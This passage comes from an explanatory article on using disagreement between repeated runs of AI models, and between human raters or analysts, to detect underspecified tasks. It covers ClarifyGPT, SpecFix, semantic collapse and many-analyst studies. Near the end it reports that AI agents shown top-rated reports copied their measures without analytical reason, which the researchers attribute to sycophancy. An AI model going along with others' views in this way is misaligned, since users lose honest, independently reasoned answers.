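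That conclusion seems stronger than the numbers support. The pairing effect is the most specific to differing interpretations, and it is only about a quarter the size of the item effect. The large variance between judges may mean only that some were stricter than others. There were also only four annotators. Chew and colleagues call such results evidence, not proof, since two annotators may agree because they share a crude shortcut or learned from the same guidelines.

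The proportion of disagreements that are real errors will vary with the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than 25% of those disagreements were pure error. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) applies the distinction between error and other disagreement to labels produced by language models. It also separates out labels that are one category away from the true one, which typically reflect minor disagreements about a boundary.

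### Experts who list different problems

In all these labelling tasks, the annotators chose from a fixed set of labels. The closest human precedent for asking an AI to make the same list several times comes from usability testing, where specialists examine a website or program and list the problems users would have with it. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. Together they reported 93 problems. All four found 20% of them, and 46% appeared on only one evaluator's list.

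Hertzum and Jacobsen then reviewed eleven studies in *The evaluator effect* (2003), a paper first published in 2001. They measured agreement as the overlap between two evaluators' lists, averaged over all pairs:

$$\text{any-two agreement} = \text{average of } \frac{|P_i \cap P_j|}{|P_i \cup P_j|}$$

$P_i$ is the set of problems that evaluator $i$ listed. If one person lists ten problems, another lists eight, and six are on both lists, they have found twelve different problems in total and their agreement is 6/12, or 50%. Average agreement in the eleven studies ranged from 5% to 65%. Lists differed among both experienced and novice evaluators, and for both severe and cosmetic problems.

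According to MeasuringU, Hertzum and Jacobsen considered using kappa but found that it didn't suit this kind of data. Calculating kappa requires knowing how often both raters said "no", and nobody can count the problems that neither evaluator thought of, or the breads that two lists both left out. For countries, one could start from a register of every candidate and count the ones missing from both lists. So whether kappa can be computed depends partly on how well the task is defined.

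*The evaluator effect* attributes the low agreement to three kinds of vagueness. Evaluators analysed the goals loosely, so they tested different scenarios. The procedures let evaluators anchor on their own starting points. The criteria for a problem were so loose that anything could pass as one, which means the task lacked a counting rule. The paper is an early case of researchers tracing differences between evaluators' lists to gaps in the task's definition.

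The evidence for that diagnosis is mixed. Evaluators using one of the methods, the cognitive walkthrough, disagreed substantially despite its strict procedure, and none of the three methods was consistently better than the others, so tightening the procedure evidently isn't enough. An evaluator may also leave out a problem by overlooking it. In *Usability Inspections by Groups of Specialists*, 11 specialists inspected a website separately and then met in groups to combine their findings. The findings of any two specialists overlapped by only 9% on average, but the specialists felt that they largely agreed. There may have been many problems that all of them would accept, with each specialist finding only some. Or their standard for a problem may have been so loose that they accepted whatever a colleague reported.

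Measuring agreement as overlap also requires deciding when two entries are the same. "The button is hard to find" and "the menu is cluttered" might be one problem or two. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, met this difficulty with AI agents that order medical tests and drugs. They ran each of 50 tasks five times with identical inputs. In one setting, a small Llama model at temperature 0.7 placed orders on 43 of the tasks, and on all 43 the complete orders differed between runs. When they compared only clinical content, such as the dose or the test requested, and left out runs that placed no order, the number fell to 28. In the other three settings clinical content never differed, but in two of them it would have if the researchers had counted the readable label attached to each medical code as clinical content. The benchmark's verdict hid much of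 the variation, since on 22 of the 43 tasks it was the same failure every time.

### Whether a run is like a rater

All runs of one model share the same weights and training, so they are more like one rater retested than a panel of raters. Stanford AIMS Lab calls variation between sampled runs the closest analogue to the error in a classic retest, and treats disagreement between judges as a separate source of variance. Generalizability theory, a method for splitting variance among several sources at once, separates the two.

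Chew and colleagues assume that a retested person's interpretation is stable and that what changes from one occasion to the next is noise. This assumption doesn't carry over to a model, which can change its interpretation on every run. In the earlier question of how many patients "over 18" have atopic dermatitis, suppose half of a large group of analysts always take this to mean age today and half always take it to mean age at diagnosis. Two analysts picked at random will disagree about half the time, but none will ever disagree with themselves. A model that picks either interpretation with equal probability will disagree with itself half the time. The same gap in the question appears as disagreement between raters in the first case and as unreliability within a rater in the second. Someone who applies the human scheme to the model's runs without looking at the queries will therefore mistake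 a gap in the task for noise.

A second model might choose "age today" every time, so its runs would agree perfectly even though the question was no clearer. Agreement between runs is therefore weaker evidence that a question is clear than agreement between people. Chew and colleagues' warning about annotators who share a shortcut applies to every pair of runs, because all runs of the same model share its habits.

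The exam study shows how much agreement can come from training alone. Tonmoy and colleagues had two more faculty members mark the same 291 criteria from the same rubric, and the two gave the same mark on only 19.6% of them. InternVL3 gave the same mark in all five runs on 49.8% of the criteria, although five identical marks are normally harder to get than two. Qwen2.5-VL also agreed with the original examiner better than the human markers agreed with one another, scoring 0.727 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily, against an average of 0.551 for pairs of humans. But the model had trained on 1,483 of that examiner's marks, while the other two markers had only the rubric, so its agreement with the examiner reflects what it learned from those marks. The disagreement between the humans suggests that the rubric left much to the markers' judgement.

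Comparing different models is closer to comparing different raters, since each model has its own training and stable habits. In the *AgentLens* tests, for example, each of the two AI judges favoured its own model family. But models from different companies learn from overlapping text, so they are not independent either. If the judgments of five models have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the variance only as much as averaging $5/(1 + 4 \times 0.5)$, or about 1.7, independent raters would.

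## Using divergent runs to detect underspecified instructions, and why agreement proves little

Agreement between one model's runs is weak evidence that a request is clear, but disagreement may be better evidence that it is unclear. Software researchers have built tools on this idea, partly because programs are easy to compare. Even if two programs look quite different, a computer can run both to check whether they do the same thing.

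### Grouping programs by what they do

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) discusses the exercise "write a function to sort a list of elements", which doesn't specify ascending or descending order. Its method for finding such gaps has four steps.

1. Give a model the same description several times and collect the programs it writes.
2. Prepare a set of test inputs, such as lists to sort.
3. Run every program on every input, and group together the programs whose outputs all match.
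4. If there is only one group, treat the description as clear. If there are several, treat it as ambiguous.

The method doesn't require knowing the correct output. Suppose two programs turn the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 and a third turns it into 3, 2, 1. The third belongs in a separate group, whichever order the user wanted.

The choice of inputs matters, though. A list of three equal numbers comes out the same in either order, so a test set with only such lists would put all three programs in one group. ClarifyGPT therefore has a language model write some difficult inputs, then makes many more by changing them slightly, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The approach doesn't suit programs that take images or files as input, or programs that return no output.

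Mu and colleagues observed that clear descriptions usually lead to programs that behave alike. In step 4, they assume that when programs behave differently, the model has interpreted the description in different ways. But a bug also makes a program behave differently. Under their rule, one faulty program out of 20 is enough to mark a description as ambiguous, even if the fault affects only one unusual input.

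### Asking a question or rewriting the description

When ClarifyGPT finds several groups, it shows the model one program from each and prompts it to work out why they differ and write questions for the user. For the sorting request, the only question is whether the order should be ascending or descending. ClarifyGPT then adds the user's answer to the description, and the model writes a final program.

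Mu and colleagues tried this on 427 exercises from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. GPT-4's programs diverged on 140 of them, about a third. Ten people answered the resulting questions, three to an exercise, and the share of exercises GPT-4 solved rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks questions about every request, even clear ones, reached 73.77%.

However, the ten people could see test cases with the correct outputs, so they knew what each exercise's author wanted. Their answers may have helped even where the description was clear and the model had made a mistake. The questions were evidently useful, but we can't conclude that all 140 descriptions were ambiguous.

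Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation*, present a tool called SpecFix that rewrites the description without asking anyone. It samples 20 programs and measures how they are divided among groups with *semantic entropy*:

$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of programs in group $i$. The entropy is 0 if all 20 programs behave alike, 1 if they split evenly between two groups, and 0.469 if 18 are in one group and 2 in another. ClarifyGPT in effect calls any description ambiguous if its entropy is above 0, whereas SpecFix tries to lower the entropy.

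SpecFix decides which group to favour by using the examples of correct input and output that many exercises contain. One exercise asks for a function that swaps the case of all letters in a message and replaces each vowel with the letter two places later in the alphabet. In 18 of 20 programs by the model DeepSeek-V3, only the consonants changed case. The other two programs changed the case of every letter as well as replacing the vowels, and only these two matched the examples, so SpecFix favoured the smaller group. It had the model compare programs from both groups and revise the description. The model added the word "Additionally" before the instruction about vowels, and every program written after that was correct.

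Jia and colleagues also tried ClarifyGPT's questions on this exercise and had the model answer them from the examples. Four of the five questions were irrelevant, the answer to the fifth was inconclusive, and the success rate fell from 10% to 0%.

Across four models and three sets of exercises, SpecFix modified 43.58% of descriptions on average. The share of correct programs rose by 30.9% in relative terms on the modified descriptions, and by 4.09 percentage points over all exercises.

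The proportion SpecFix modified ranged from 17% to 40% on extended versions of MBPP and HumanEval, and from 66% to 82% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. Competition problems are harder, but probably not that much vaguer. The models solved only 29% to 38% of them before any repair. SpecFix acts whenever the programs disagree or fail an example, so both ambiguity and a model's lack of skill can trigger it.

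If a description has no examples, SpecFix favours the largest group. This makes later runs agree, but they may agree on something the user didn't want. In the exercise about vowels, the largest group was wrong.

### Agents with part of the instructions missing

Agents make the comparison harder because they carry out long tasks with many steps and may leave behind a changed file system or a finished report. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, compare the end states of repeated trials. They start from tasks with complete instructions and use a language model to identify pieces of information that they could remove. Each piece belongs to one of four types:

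- **Goal:** what to produce, or what counts as success or completion.
- **Constraint:** rules and thresholds, such as what makes a customer a "top" customer.
- **Input:** which file, database or tool to use.
- **Context:** background knowledge, such as who belongs to "the team".

The goal type includes a missing completion boundary. One example is "Write the summary", which leaves out the subject, the reader and the length.

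The language model also estimates how much each piece matters and how easily an agent could guess it. Pu and colleagues prioritize pieces that matter and are hard to guess. They delete one or two, run several trials of the altered task, and classify it by the results. An end state here is a record of which task checkpoints the agent passed.

For office work, they made 233 altered tasks from 13 tasks in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company in which agents do the jobs of staff.

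| Class | What happened in the trials | Altered office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | No trial succeeded | 146 |
| Divergent | At least one trial succeeded, and the end states differed | 54 |
| Benign | Trials succeeded and all reached the same end state | 15 |
| New task | No trial succeeded, and all reached the same end state | 18 |

The definition of an outcome-critical task, as written, also covers every new task. Pu and colleagues distinguish the two by having a language model judge whether the agents followed the altered instructions. For example, deleting the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users. An agent that returns all of them fails the original checks even though it followed the instructions it was given.

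Only 23% of the altered tasks were divergent. The share whose runs varied may well be higher, because the outcome-critical class includes any tasks whose trials all failed in different ways. The checkpoints could also miss some variation, since two agents can write quite different summaries and pass the same checks.

Some failures were probably not caused by the missing information. Even with complete instructions, each of the five models Pu and colleagues evaluated left four to six of the 13 original tasks unsolved after three attempts.

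An agent that asks for missing information reveals the gap in its instructions in a single run, without any need to compare runs. Pu and colleagues tested this by giving agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. On MCP-Atlas, a set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every original task in at least one of three attempts. It solved 42.3% of the tasks when goal information was removed, and 73.1% when it could also ask questions.

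Models differ greatly in how readily they ask for clarification. On the altered tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which involve repairing real software, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials and Gemini 3 Flash never did. The wording of the request seems to matter too. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to confidently make a wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail may have made the gap easier to notice.

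*LHAW* covers only tasks that originally had one intended result. Pu and colleagues leave out requests with several valid interpretations, so we can't infer from their figures how agents would behave on a request such as the list of breads.

### When every run makes the same choice

ClarifyGPT can detect a gap in the instructions only if different runs fill it differently. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* describes an MBPP exercise where the runs agreed despite such a gap. The exercise asks for the maximum value in a list that contains whole numbers, decimals and text. The description doesn't define the maximum of such a list, which could be the largest whole number, the largest number of any kind, or the last item in alphabetical order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number of any kind. The exercise's tests accept only the largest whole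 number, so every program failed, and comparing the programs didn't reveal the problem.

The study calls this *semantic collapse*: repeated runs all settle on one interpretation of a task that allows several. If $\mathbb{I}(d)$ is the set of programs that fit description $d$, and $\text{supp}_{\equiv}(d)$ is the set of groups that the model's programs fall into, collapse means that

$$|\text{supp}_{\equiv}(d)| = 1 \quad \text{although} \quad |\mathbb{I}(d)| > 1$$

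Collapse is *benign* if the single group of programs matches what the user intended and *detrimental* if it doesn't. Someone who sees only the programs can't tell which has happened, because the runs agree in both cases.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 0.8. They covered the same three sets of exercises as SpecFix, along with versions that researchers had deliberately made underspecified. MBPP had three such versions, with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions.

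The usual assumption held on average. The study measures inconsistency as the chance that two randomly chosen programs give different outputs on a random test input. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, underspecification raised inconsistency by a factor of 2.79. But this average includes many exercises on which all ten programs behaved identically. On the ambiguous version of MBPP, the share of exercises with only one group changed as follows.

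| Model | 5 programs | 10 programs | 25 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5% | 59.8% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.4% | 50.3% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.7% | 73.0% | 23.8% |

Qwen3's large drop between 10 and 25 programs suggests that on about half the exercises, the first disagreement appeared only after the tenth program. Claude and GPT-4.1-mini changed much less, so they may never produce a second interpretation of many of the remaining exercises.

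Detrimental collapse also occurred on the original exercises, which researchers generally regard as well specified. Depending on the model, it affected about 3% of HumanEval exercises, 10% to 16% of MBPP and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench. On the underspecified versions of MBPP, the rate rose to between 23% and 55%. Underspecification barely changed the rate on LiveCodeBench, which suggests the models were consistently wrong there mainly because the problems are hard. The study counts any single group of incorrect programs as detrimental collapse, so the term covers shared mistakes as well as shared interpretations.

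For GPT-4.1-mini on the ambiguous exercises, the ten programs agreed on 50.3% of exercises and were all wrong on 23.0%, so when they agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time. For contradictory descriptions, they were wrong in 87% of the cases where they agreed. "Wrong" here means that the program didn't match the original exercise. A person who saw only the altered description might have made the same choice, but that doesn't help a user who had the other meaning in mind.

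The study's underspecified descriptions are artificial, and all the exercises are in Python, so the rates may differ for ordinary requests. But underspecified descriptions also occur naturally. The maximum-value exercise is from the original MBPP, and Jia and colleagues found others. In one, the program must compute the surface area of a square pyramid from its base edge and height, but the description doesn't specify whether the height is vertical or along the slope. For a base edge of 3 and a height of 4, the description gives the answer 33, which is right only if the height is along the slope ($9 + 2 \times 3 \times 4$). All 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs used the vertical height, which gives about 34.6.

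ClarifyGPT would have treated the pyramid description as clear, because the programs formed only one group. SpecFix caught the problem by checking the programs against the example in the description. In general, finding a detrimental collapse requires information from outside the runs about the intended result, such as an example, a test or an answer from the user.

### Questions can only concern visible differences

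The same study simulated conversations to see how much clarifying questions would help. GPT-4.1-mini wrote up to ten programs for each description. If the programs fell into more than one group, it wrote a clarifying question, and a second language model with access to the intended program answered as the user. The process repeated with the improved description until all the programs agreed.

On the ambiguous MBPP exercises, the share solved rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% after about four. GPT-4.1-mini solves about 76% of the original exercises, so the questions recovered less than half of the drop caused by the ambiguity. They recovered most of the drop on the underspecified version of HumanEval, where the share solved rose from 71.4% to 82.9%, only 1.2 points below the original. The descriptions there include examples of correct outputs, which partly make up for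 the missing information. On contradictory MBPP exercises, the share solved rose only from 11.2% to 13.8%.

Detrimental collapse, where the programs agree on a wrong answer, became more common during these conversations. On the ambiguous exercises, it occurred 23.0% of the time before any questions, 37.3% after one question and 48.7% at the end. The rise is partly due to the stopping rule, since a conversation ends only when all programs agree, and by then every exercise counts as either solved or collapsed on a wrong answer. Still, a user who saw the programs come to agree would have had no sign that almost half of the final programs were wrong.

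The questions often missed the main problem because the model based them on differences between its own programs. Suppose two programs for the maximum-value exercise both count decimals when finding the largest number, but one returns nothing for an empty list and the other stops with an error. The model will ask about empty lists, and the user's answer will make the programs agree without anyone having discussed whether decimals should count. So even when runs disagree, their differences may reveal only some of what the description left open.

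### What ten matching runs rule out

Suppose each new run has a probability $\epsilon$ of falling outside the group seen so far. The probability that $k$ independent runs all stay inside it is $(1-\epsilon)^k$. If we want to reject any value of $\epsilon$ that would make such a result rarer than $\delta$, we set $(1-\epsilon)^k = \delta$ and solve for $k$:

$$k = \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\epsilon)}$$

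*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* uses this formula, rounded up to a whole number, to decide how many runs are enough. With $\delta = 0.05$ (95% confidence), the formula gives the following limits.

| Matching runs | Highest chance of a different result that they leave open |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

After ten matching runs, the chance that the next run differs could still be anywhere from zero to about 26%, at 95% confidence. If the chance were above 26%, ten matching runs would occur less than 5% of the time.

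The limit for five runs is slightly too optimistic. A model that chose between two interpretations with equal probability would produce five matching runs $2 \times 0.5^5$, or 6.25%, of the time, since the runs could match on either interpretation. So five matching runs don't rule out an even split at 95% confidence.

Reaching the 1% limit is expensive. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 378 MBPP exercises cost about $13 with ten programs per exercise and would have cost over $391 with 300. Researchers have instead generated fewer programs as the best models became more expensive. According to the study, the number per description has fallen from 25 in the ClarifyGPT work to 10 and then 5 in later research on related methods.

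Jia and colleagues settled on 20 programs for SpecFix because using more hardly changed the average entropy. It rose from 0.096 with five programs to 0.112 with 20 and then only fluctuated. This is a sensible way to choose a sample size for estimating an average, but an interpretation that appears in one run out of 50 adds very little to the average entropy and will usually be absent from a sample of 20.

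More runs can't solve the problem, because the formula concerns the model, not the description. If the model always takes "height" to mean vertical height, a million runs will agree even though the description is ambiguous.

The limit also applies only to differences that the test inputs can detect. The study's main results used the tests supplied with the exercises. With 1,000 inputs based on a language model's suggestions instead, detrimental collapse for Claude Sonnet 4.5 became 3% to 14% more common on most of the underspecified sets, probably because these inputs were worse at distinguishing incorrect programs from one another. On underspecified LiveCodeBench, however, the rate fell by about half.

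### Making the runs more varied

If runs are too similar, raising the temperature should bring out more of the interpretations a model can produce. This helped a little in the experiments. On the original MBPP exercises, raising GPT-4.1-mini's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced detrimental collapse from 15.1% to 10.3%, at no extra cost.

Users of some recent models can't do this. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn developers that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error if they set the temperature or either of two related sampling controls. Anthropic tells developers to omit all three for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI has had a similar restriction since at least its GPT-5 generation. GPT-5 mini accepts only the default temperature of 1, according to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

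Runs of these models can still differ, because a fixed temperature isn't necessarily zero. But users can no longer raise the temperature to increase the variation, or repeat the published experiments at the same settings. If ten runs agree, users can pay for more runs, reword the request or try another model.

Adding a second model helps only where its habits differ from the first one's, and results from SpecFix suggest that models often share habits. Jia and colleagues report that descriptions rewritten to suit one model improved the results of other models by 10.48% on average. If each model had misread the descriptions in its own way, a correction aimed at one would have done little for the rest. But the overlap is far from complete. On MBPP, descriptions rewritten for GPT-4o-mini lowered the success rates of all three other models by between 3 and 6 percentage points.

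*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* found frequent collapse in all three models it tested, each from a different company. It doesn't report how often the models settled on the same interpretation, which would show how much a second model adds.

### Why the inference is asymmetric

Disagreement between runs is stronger evidence that a request is underspecified than agreement is that it's clear. Suppose ten runs disagree on 40% of underspecified requests, which is within the range for the underspecified MBPP exercises, and on 15% of clear requests, which is only a guess. By Bayes' rule, described in the first section, disagreement then multiplies the odds that a request is underspecified by $0.40/0.15$, or about 2.7, and agreement multiplies them by $0.60/0.85$, or about 0.7. Someone who initially put the probability at 50% would move to 73% after seeing disagreement, but only to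 41% after seeing agreement.

Better models would make disagreement more informative but would hardly change how informative agreement is. If clear requests never produced disagreement, a single divergent run would prove that the instructions had a gap. Agreement would still lower the probability of a gap only from 50% to 37.5%, because 60% of underspecified requests would also produce agreement. Agreement would be strong evidence only if models varied their answers whenever the instructions allowed it, and the experiments on collapse suggest that they often don't.

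Disagreement between runs is less informative on difficult tasks, because a model that can't solve a problem may fail differently each time, even if the request is clear.

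## Tracing the spread to choices the question left open

Disagreement between runs can suggest that a request has a gap without showing where it is. With short programs, grouping those that behave alike and comparing the groups gives a good hint. But a data analysis usually ends in a number, and ten runs can return ten different numbers, so grouping by result doesn't help much. Researchers can instead record the choices made in each run, group the runs by one choice at a time, and measure how much spread remains within the groups. If most of the spread disappears when they group by a choice that the question didn't settle, they have probably found the gap.

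A *fork* is a choice between two or more defensible options in an analysis, such as whether to drop people who skipped a survey question or estimate their answers. The idea of tracing disagreement to forks comes from studies in which many human teams analysed the same data.

### Human teams with the same data

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer players with dark skin are more likely than players with light skin to receive red cards. The teams' answers, given as odds ratios, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds are 31% higher for dark-skinned players. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant positive effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, the characteristics that an analysis adjusts for. Neither the analysts' expertise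 nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences in their answers.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimated effects ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Breznau and colleagues observed every step of each team's work and expected this to explain far more of the variation than earlier studies had. The teams' choices explained very little of it. In a 2024 study led by Albert Menkveld, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about the quality of a market. Gao and Xiao (2026) report in *When AI Analysts Disagree* that the differences between those teams rivalled the statistical uncertainty within any single team's analysis.

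In 2021 two sociologists reanalysed the soccer data and argued that the main cause of the disagreement was an unclear question. They found at least four interpretations in the teams' reports. The literal interpretation is only about whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, so it needs no control variables. Most teams took the question to be about discrimination and compared players who were otherwise alike, for example in age and position. Some teams looked for whatever best predicted red cards and checked whether skin tone was among the predictors. Others explored freely and sometimes chose unorthodox methods to add variety to the results.

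The sociologists then kept to the discrimination question and had a computer run 486 versions of the analysis, covering every combination of the control variables and formats they considered reasonable. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, but the standard deviation was only 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the teams. Among the ten teams that had clearly investigated discrimination, the standard deviation was 0.10.

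This supports the diagnosis less strongly than it seems. Some of the 486 versions had no controls for player characteristics, so they answered the literal question, and their results fell within the same narrow range. So in these data, it hardly mattered whether a team took the question literally or as one about discrimination. Most of the extra spread must have come from somewhere else, such as exploratory analyses or mistakes in preparing the data, neither of which the computer-generated versions included. Two of the 29 teams reported odds ratios of about 2.9, and they probably account for around three-quarters of the variance among all 29. The result for the ten teams is better evidence, but teams that state their question clearly may also be more careful in other ways.

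A narrow range doesn't make the answer right, either. The data don't include the minutes each player spent on the field, for example, and the sociologists thought it fairly likely that the apparent discrimination would vanish if an analysis could adjust for such missing factors.

The immigration study drew a similar objection. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that the teams had tested several hypotheses, not one. The data contained two measures of immigration and six of support for policies in areas such as pensions and housing, so there were twelve possible pairings. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, welcomed the call for careful hypotheses but defended the design, because social scientists often start with a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. On this view, the loose question was realistic.

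If the twelve pairings had very different answers, a team's choice of measures should explain much of the variation in its results. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested 15 influential choices from the study, including the measures of immigration and policy support. Together, these choices explained about 2% of the variance among estimates from the same human team. Engzell was right that the question was loose, but that doesn't seem to have caused most of the spread. But the paper's method mostly adds up the effects of separate choices, so it could miss effects that appear only when certain choices are combined.

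### Dollars or shares

AI agents make this kind of study much cheaper. Menkveld's project took about 27 person-years. Gao and Xiao ran a similar one with 150 agents in about 25 hours for $1,558. Their agents, 100 based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6, separately analyzed the same 2015–2024 trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. For each of six market properties, each agent had to choose a measure, estimate its average yearly change, and test whether that change differed from zero.

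One of the six was trading volume. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares typically found that it fell by 4.6% a year. Both can be true because the fund's price rose steeply over the decade, so fewer shares could change hands for more money. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so no agent could tell from its own error estimate that another agent had found the opposite.

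Gao and Xiao describe the spread with the *interquartile range* (IQR), which is the width of the range covered by the middle half of the estimates. For volume, the IQR was 10.69 percentage points a year. Among agents that had made the same choice between dollars and shares, it was only 0.11 to 0.25.

They also calculated how much of the variance each fork explains, a quantity called $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared distance from the group's mean}}{\text{average squared distance from the overall mean}}$$

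Suppose four runs return 7, 5, −3 and −5. The overall mean is 1, and the average squared distance from it is 26. If the first two runs used dollars and the last two used shares, the group means are 6 and −4. Every run is 1 away from its group's mean, so $R^2$ is $1 - 1/26$, or 0.96. If the dollar runs had instead returned 7 and −5, and the share runs 5 and −3, both groups would have a mean of 1, and $R^2$ would be 0. For the 150 real estimates of volume, the choice between dollars and shares gave an $R^2$ of 0.95.

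This is about as clear as such evidence gets. The question didn't give a unit for "trading volume", the two units lead to opposite answers, and agents that used the same unit nearly always agreed. Adding one word to name the unit would fix the question.

The size of the spread, however, is weak evidence of how much the question left open. Sixty of the 150 agents counted shares, and most or all of the others used dollars. The lower end of the middle half therefore falls among the share results and the upper end among the dollar results, so the IQR is the distance between the two answers. If fewer than a quarter of the agents had counted shares, the IQR would have been tiny, even though the question would have been just as vague. Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents based on OpenAI's Codex models; 34 counted shares, and the IQR for volume fell to 1.69.

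Even 1.69 is several times the IQR among Claude agents that used the same unit. The Codex agents almost all agreed on the unit, so they must have differed over something else that the Claude agents mostly handled the same way. Agreement within a group can also reflect one model's habits.

### When the leading fork explains little

The results for the other five questions were less clear-cut. The table lists the choice that explained the most spread for each question. "Log or level" means whether the agent measured the trend in a quantity's logarithm or in the quantity itself.

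| Property of the market | IQR, all agents | Leading fork | $R^2$ | IQR within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 0.95 | 0.11–0.25 |
| Gap between quoted buying and selling prices | 0.43 | Log or level | 0.88 | 0.003–0.11 |
| Effect of a trade on the price | 10.34 | Type of measure | 0.62 | 1.35–2.59, leaving out one group of six agents |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Log or level | 0.21 | 0.005–0.12 |
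| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 0.17 | 1.45–2.73 |
| Trading cost measured after prices adjust | 5.28 | Weighting of trades | 0.14 | 1.26–3.26 |

Here, a market is efficient if past price changes don't help predict future ones. Two accepted measures of this in finance are *autocorrelation*, which measures whether a rise tends to follow a rise, and the *variance ratio*, which tests whether price changes over longer periods vary as much as they would if each step were unpredictable.

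Agents that used autocorrelation also had to choose between its signed and absolute values. If autocorrelation moves from −0.04 to −0.02, the signed value rises, but the absolute value, which ignores the minus sign, falls. Among the Claude agents, the median estimate was an increase of 1.6% a year with absolute values and a decrease of 0.6% with signed ones.

But the choice between absolute and signed values explained only 17% of the overall variance, and the choice of measure only 16%. In at least one of the groups, the IQR was larger than for all 150 agents together. The question "Has the market become more efficient?" seems to leave several choices open, and settling any one would leave most of the spread in place.

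Grouping runs by choice can show that a particular gap in the question matters, but it doesn't show that vagueness caused all the remaining spread. The rest could come from choices nobody recorded, combinations of recorded choices, or faulty code.

The volatility results show why it helps to report both statistics. The leading fork had an $R^2$ of only 0.21, yet the IQR fell from 0.54 to 0.12 or less within its groups. This can happen because a few extreme estimates can dominate the variance without changing the IQR. The fork probably explains why typical agents differed, but not why a few gave extreme estimates.

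In small samples, $R^2$ can also be high by luck. Splitting ten runs into two groups at random gives an average $R^2$ of 1/9, or about 0.11. Trying several forks and reporting the best one raises the figure further. With 150 runs, the average for a random split is below 0.01, so luck isn't a serious worry for the figures in the table.

### Forks that nobody takes

Repeated runs reveal an open choice only if some of them choose differently. All 50 Opus agents measured market efficiency with variance ratios, while 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation. Someone using only Opus could have run it 50 times without learning that the question left the measure open. This is the same semantic collapse described for short programs, here affecting one choice in a larger analysis.

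Mixing the two Claude models exposed that fork but not all the others. All 150 agents estimated the change by fitting a straight-line trend. None calculated relative changes from one period to the next, although 58% of the human teams in Menkveld's study had. Gao and Xiao suspect that the wording of the instructions encouraged trend lines, which may partly explain the omission.

They concluded that it is better to list the choices directly than to wait for repeated runs to reveal them. In their later system, one agent reads a published study's data and code and lists every choice it can find. Another agent judges which options are valid, and a third runs the valid combinations. They applied the system to ten published studies, at a median cost of $56 each. In one study, the published conclusion held in 58% of the valid analyses that used the original definition of the outcome and in 2% of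 those that used an alternative definition.

The list still depends on which model writes it. When a model from another company repeated the whole procedure, the two models agreed on the validity of 66% of the options that both had listed. They agreed more often about statistical technique (74%) than about what to measure and on whom (60%). For one of the ten studies, the other model never proposed a control for existing trends that the original model had put in every analysis. The study's conclusion survived in 46% of the other model's analyses, compared with 10% of the original model's.

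Part of that disagreement is about what counts as a fork. An option counts only if it is defensible, and a run that takes an indefensible one has made a mistake. Telling a vague question from a faulty answer therefore depends on judging which methods are acceptable, and those judgements sometimes differ between models, as they do between people.

### Agreement through copying

Gao and Xiao also tested whether the agents' estimates would converge if the agents could see one another's work. Two other AI agents reviewed each report, rated it and described its weaknesses, and the original agent then revised it. On average, the agents changed 42% of their measures, but their estimates barely converged. The IQR changed by less than 11% for every question, and more estimates moved away from the median (36%) than towards it (28%).

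Next, each agent saw the five highest-rated reports and revised its own again. This time, the IQR fell by 80–99% among agents whose measures converged. For market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to variance ratios, the measure in the top reports.

The agents' switches between volume measures suggest that they were copying rather than finding better reasons. Of those using dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. If the groups were still about 90 and 60 at that point, the switches would have left the agents divided, with roughly a third using dollars and two-thirds using shares. Gao and Xiao found no analytical rationale for the switches and attribute the convergence to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with the views put to them.

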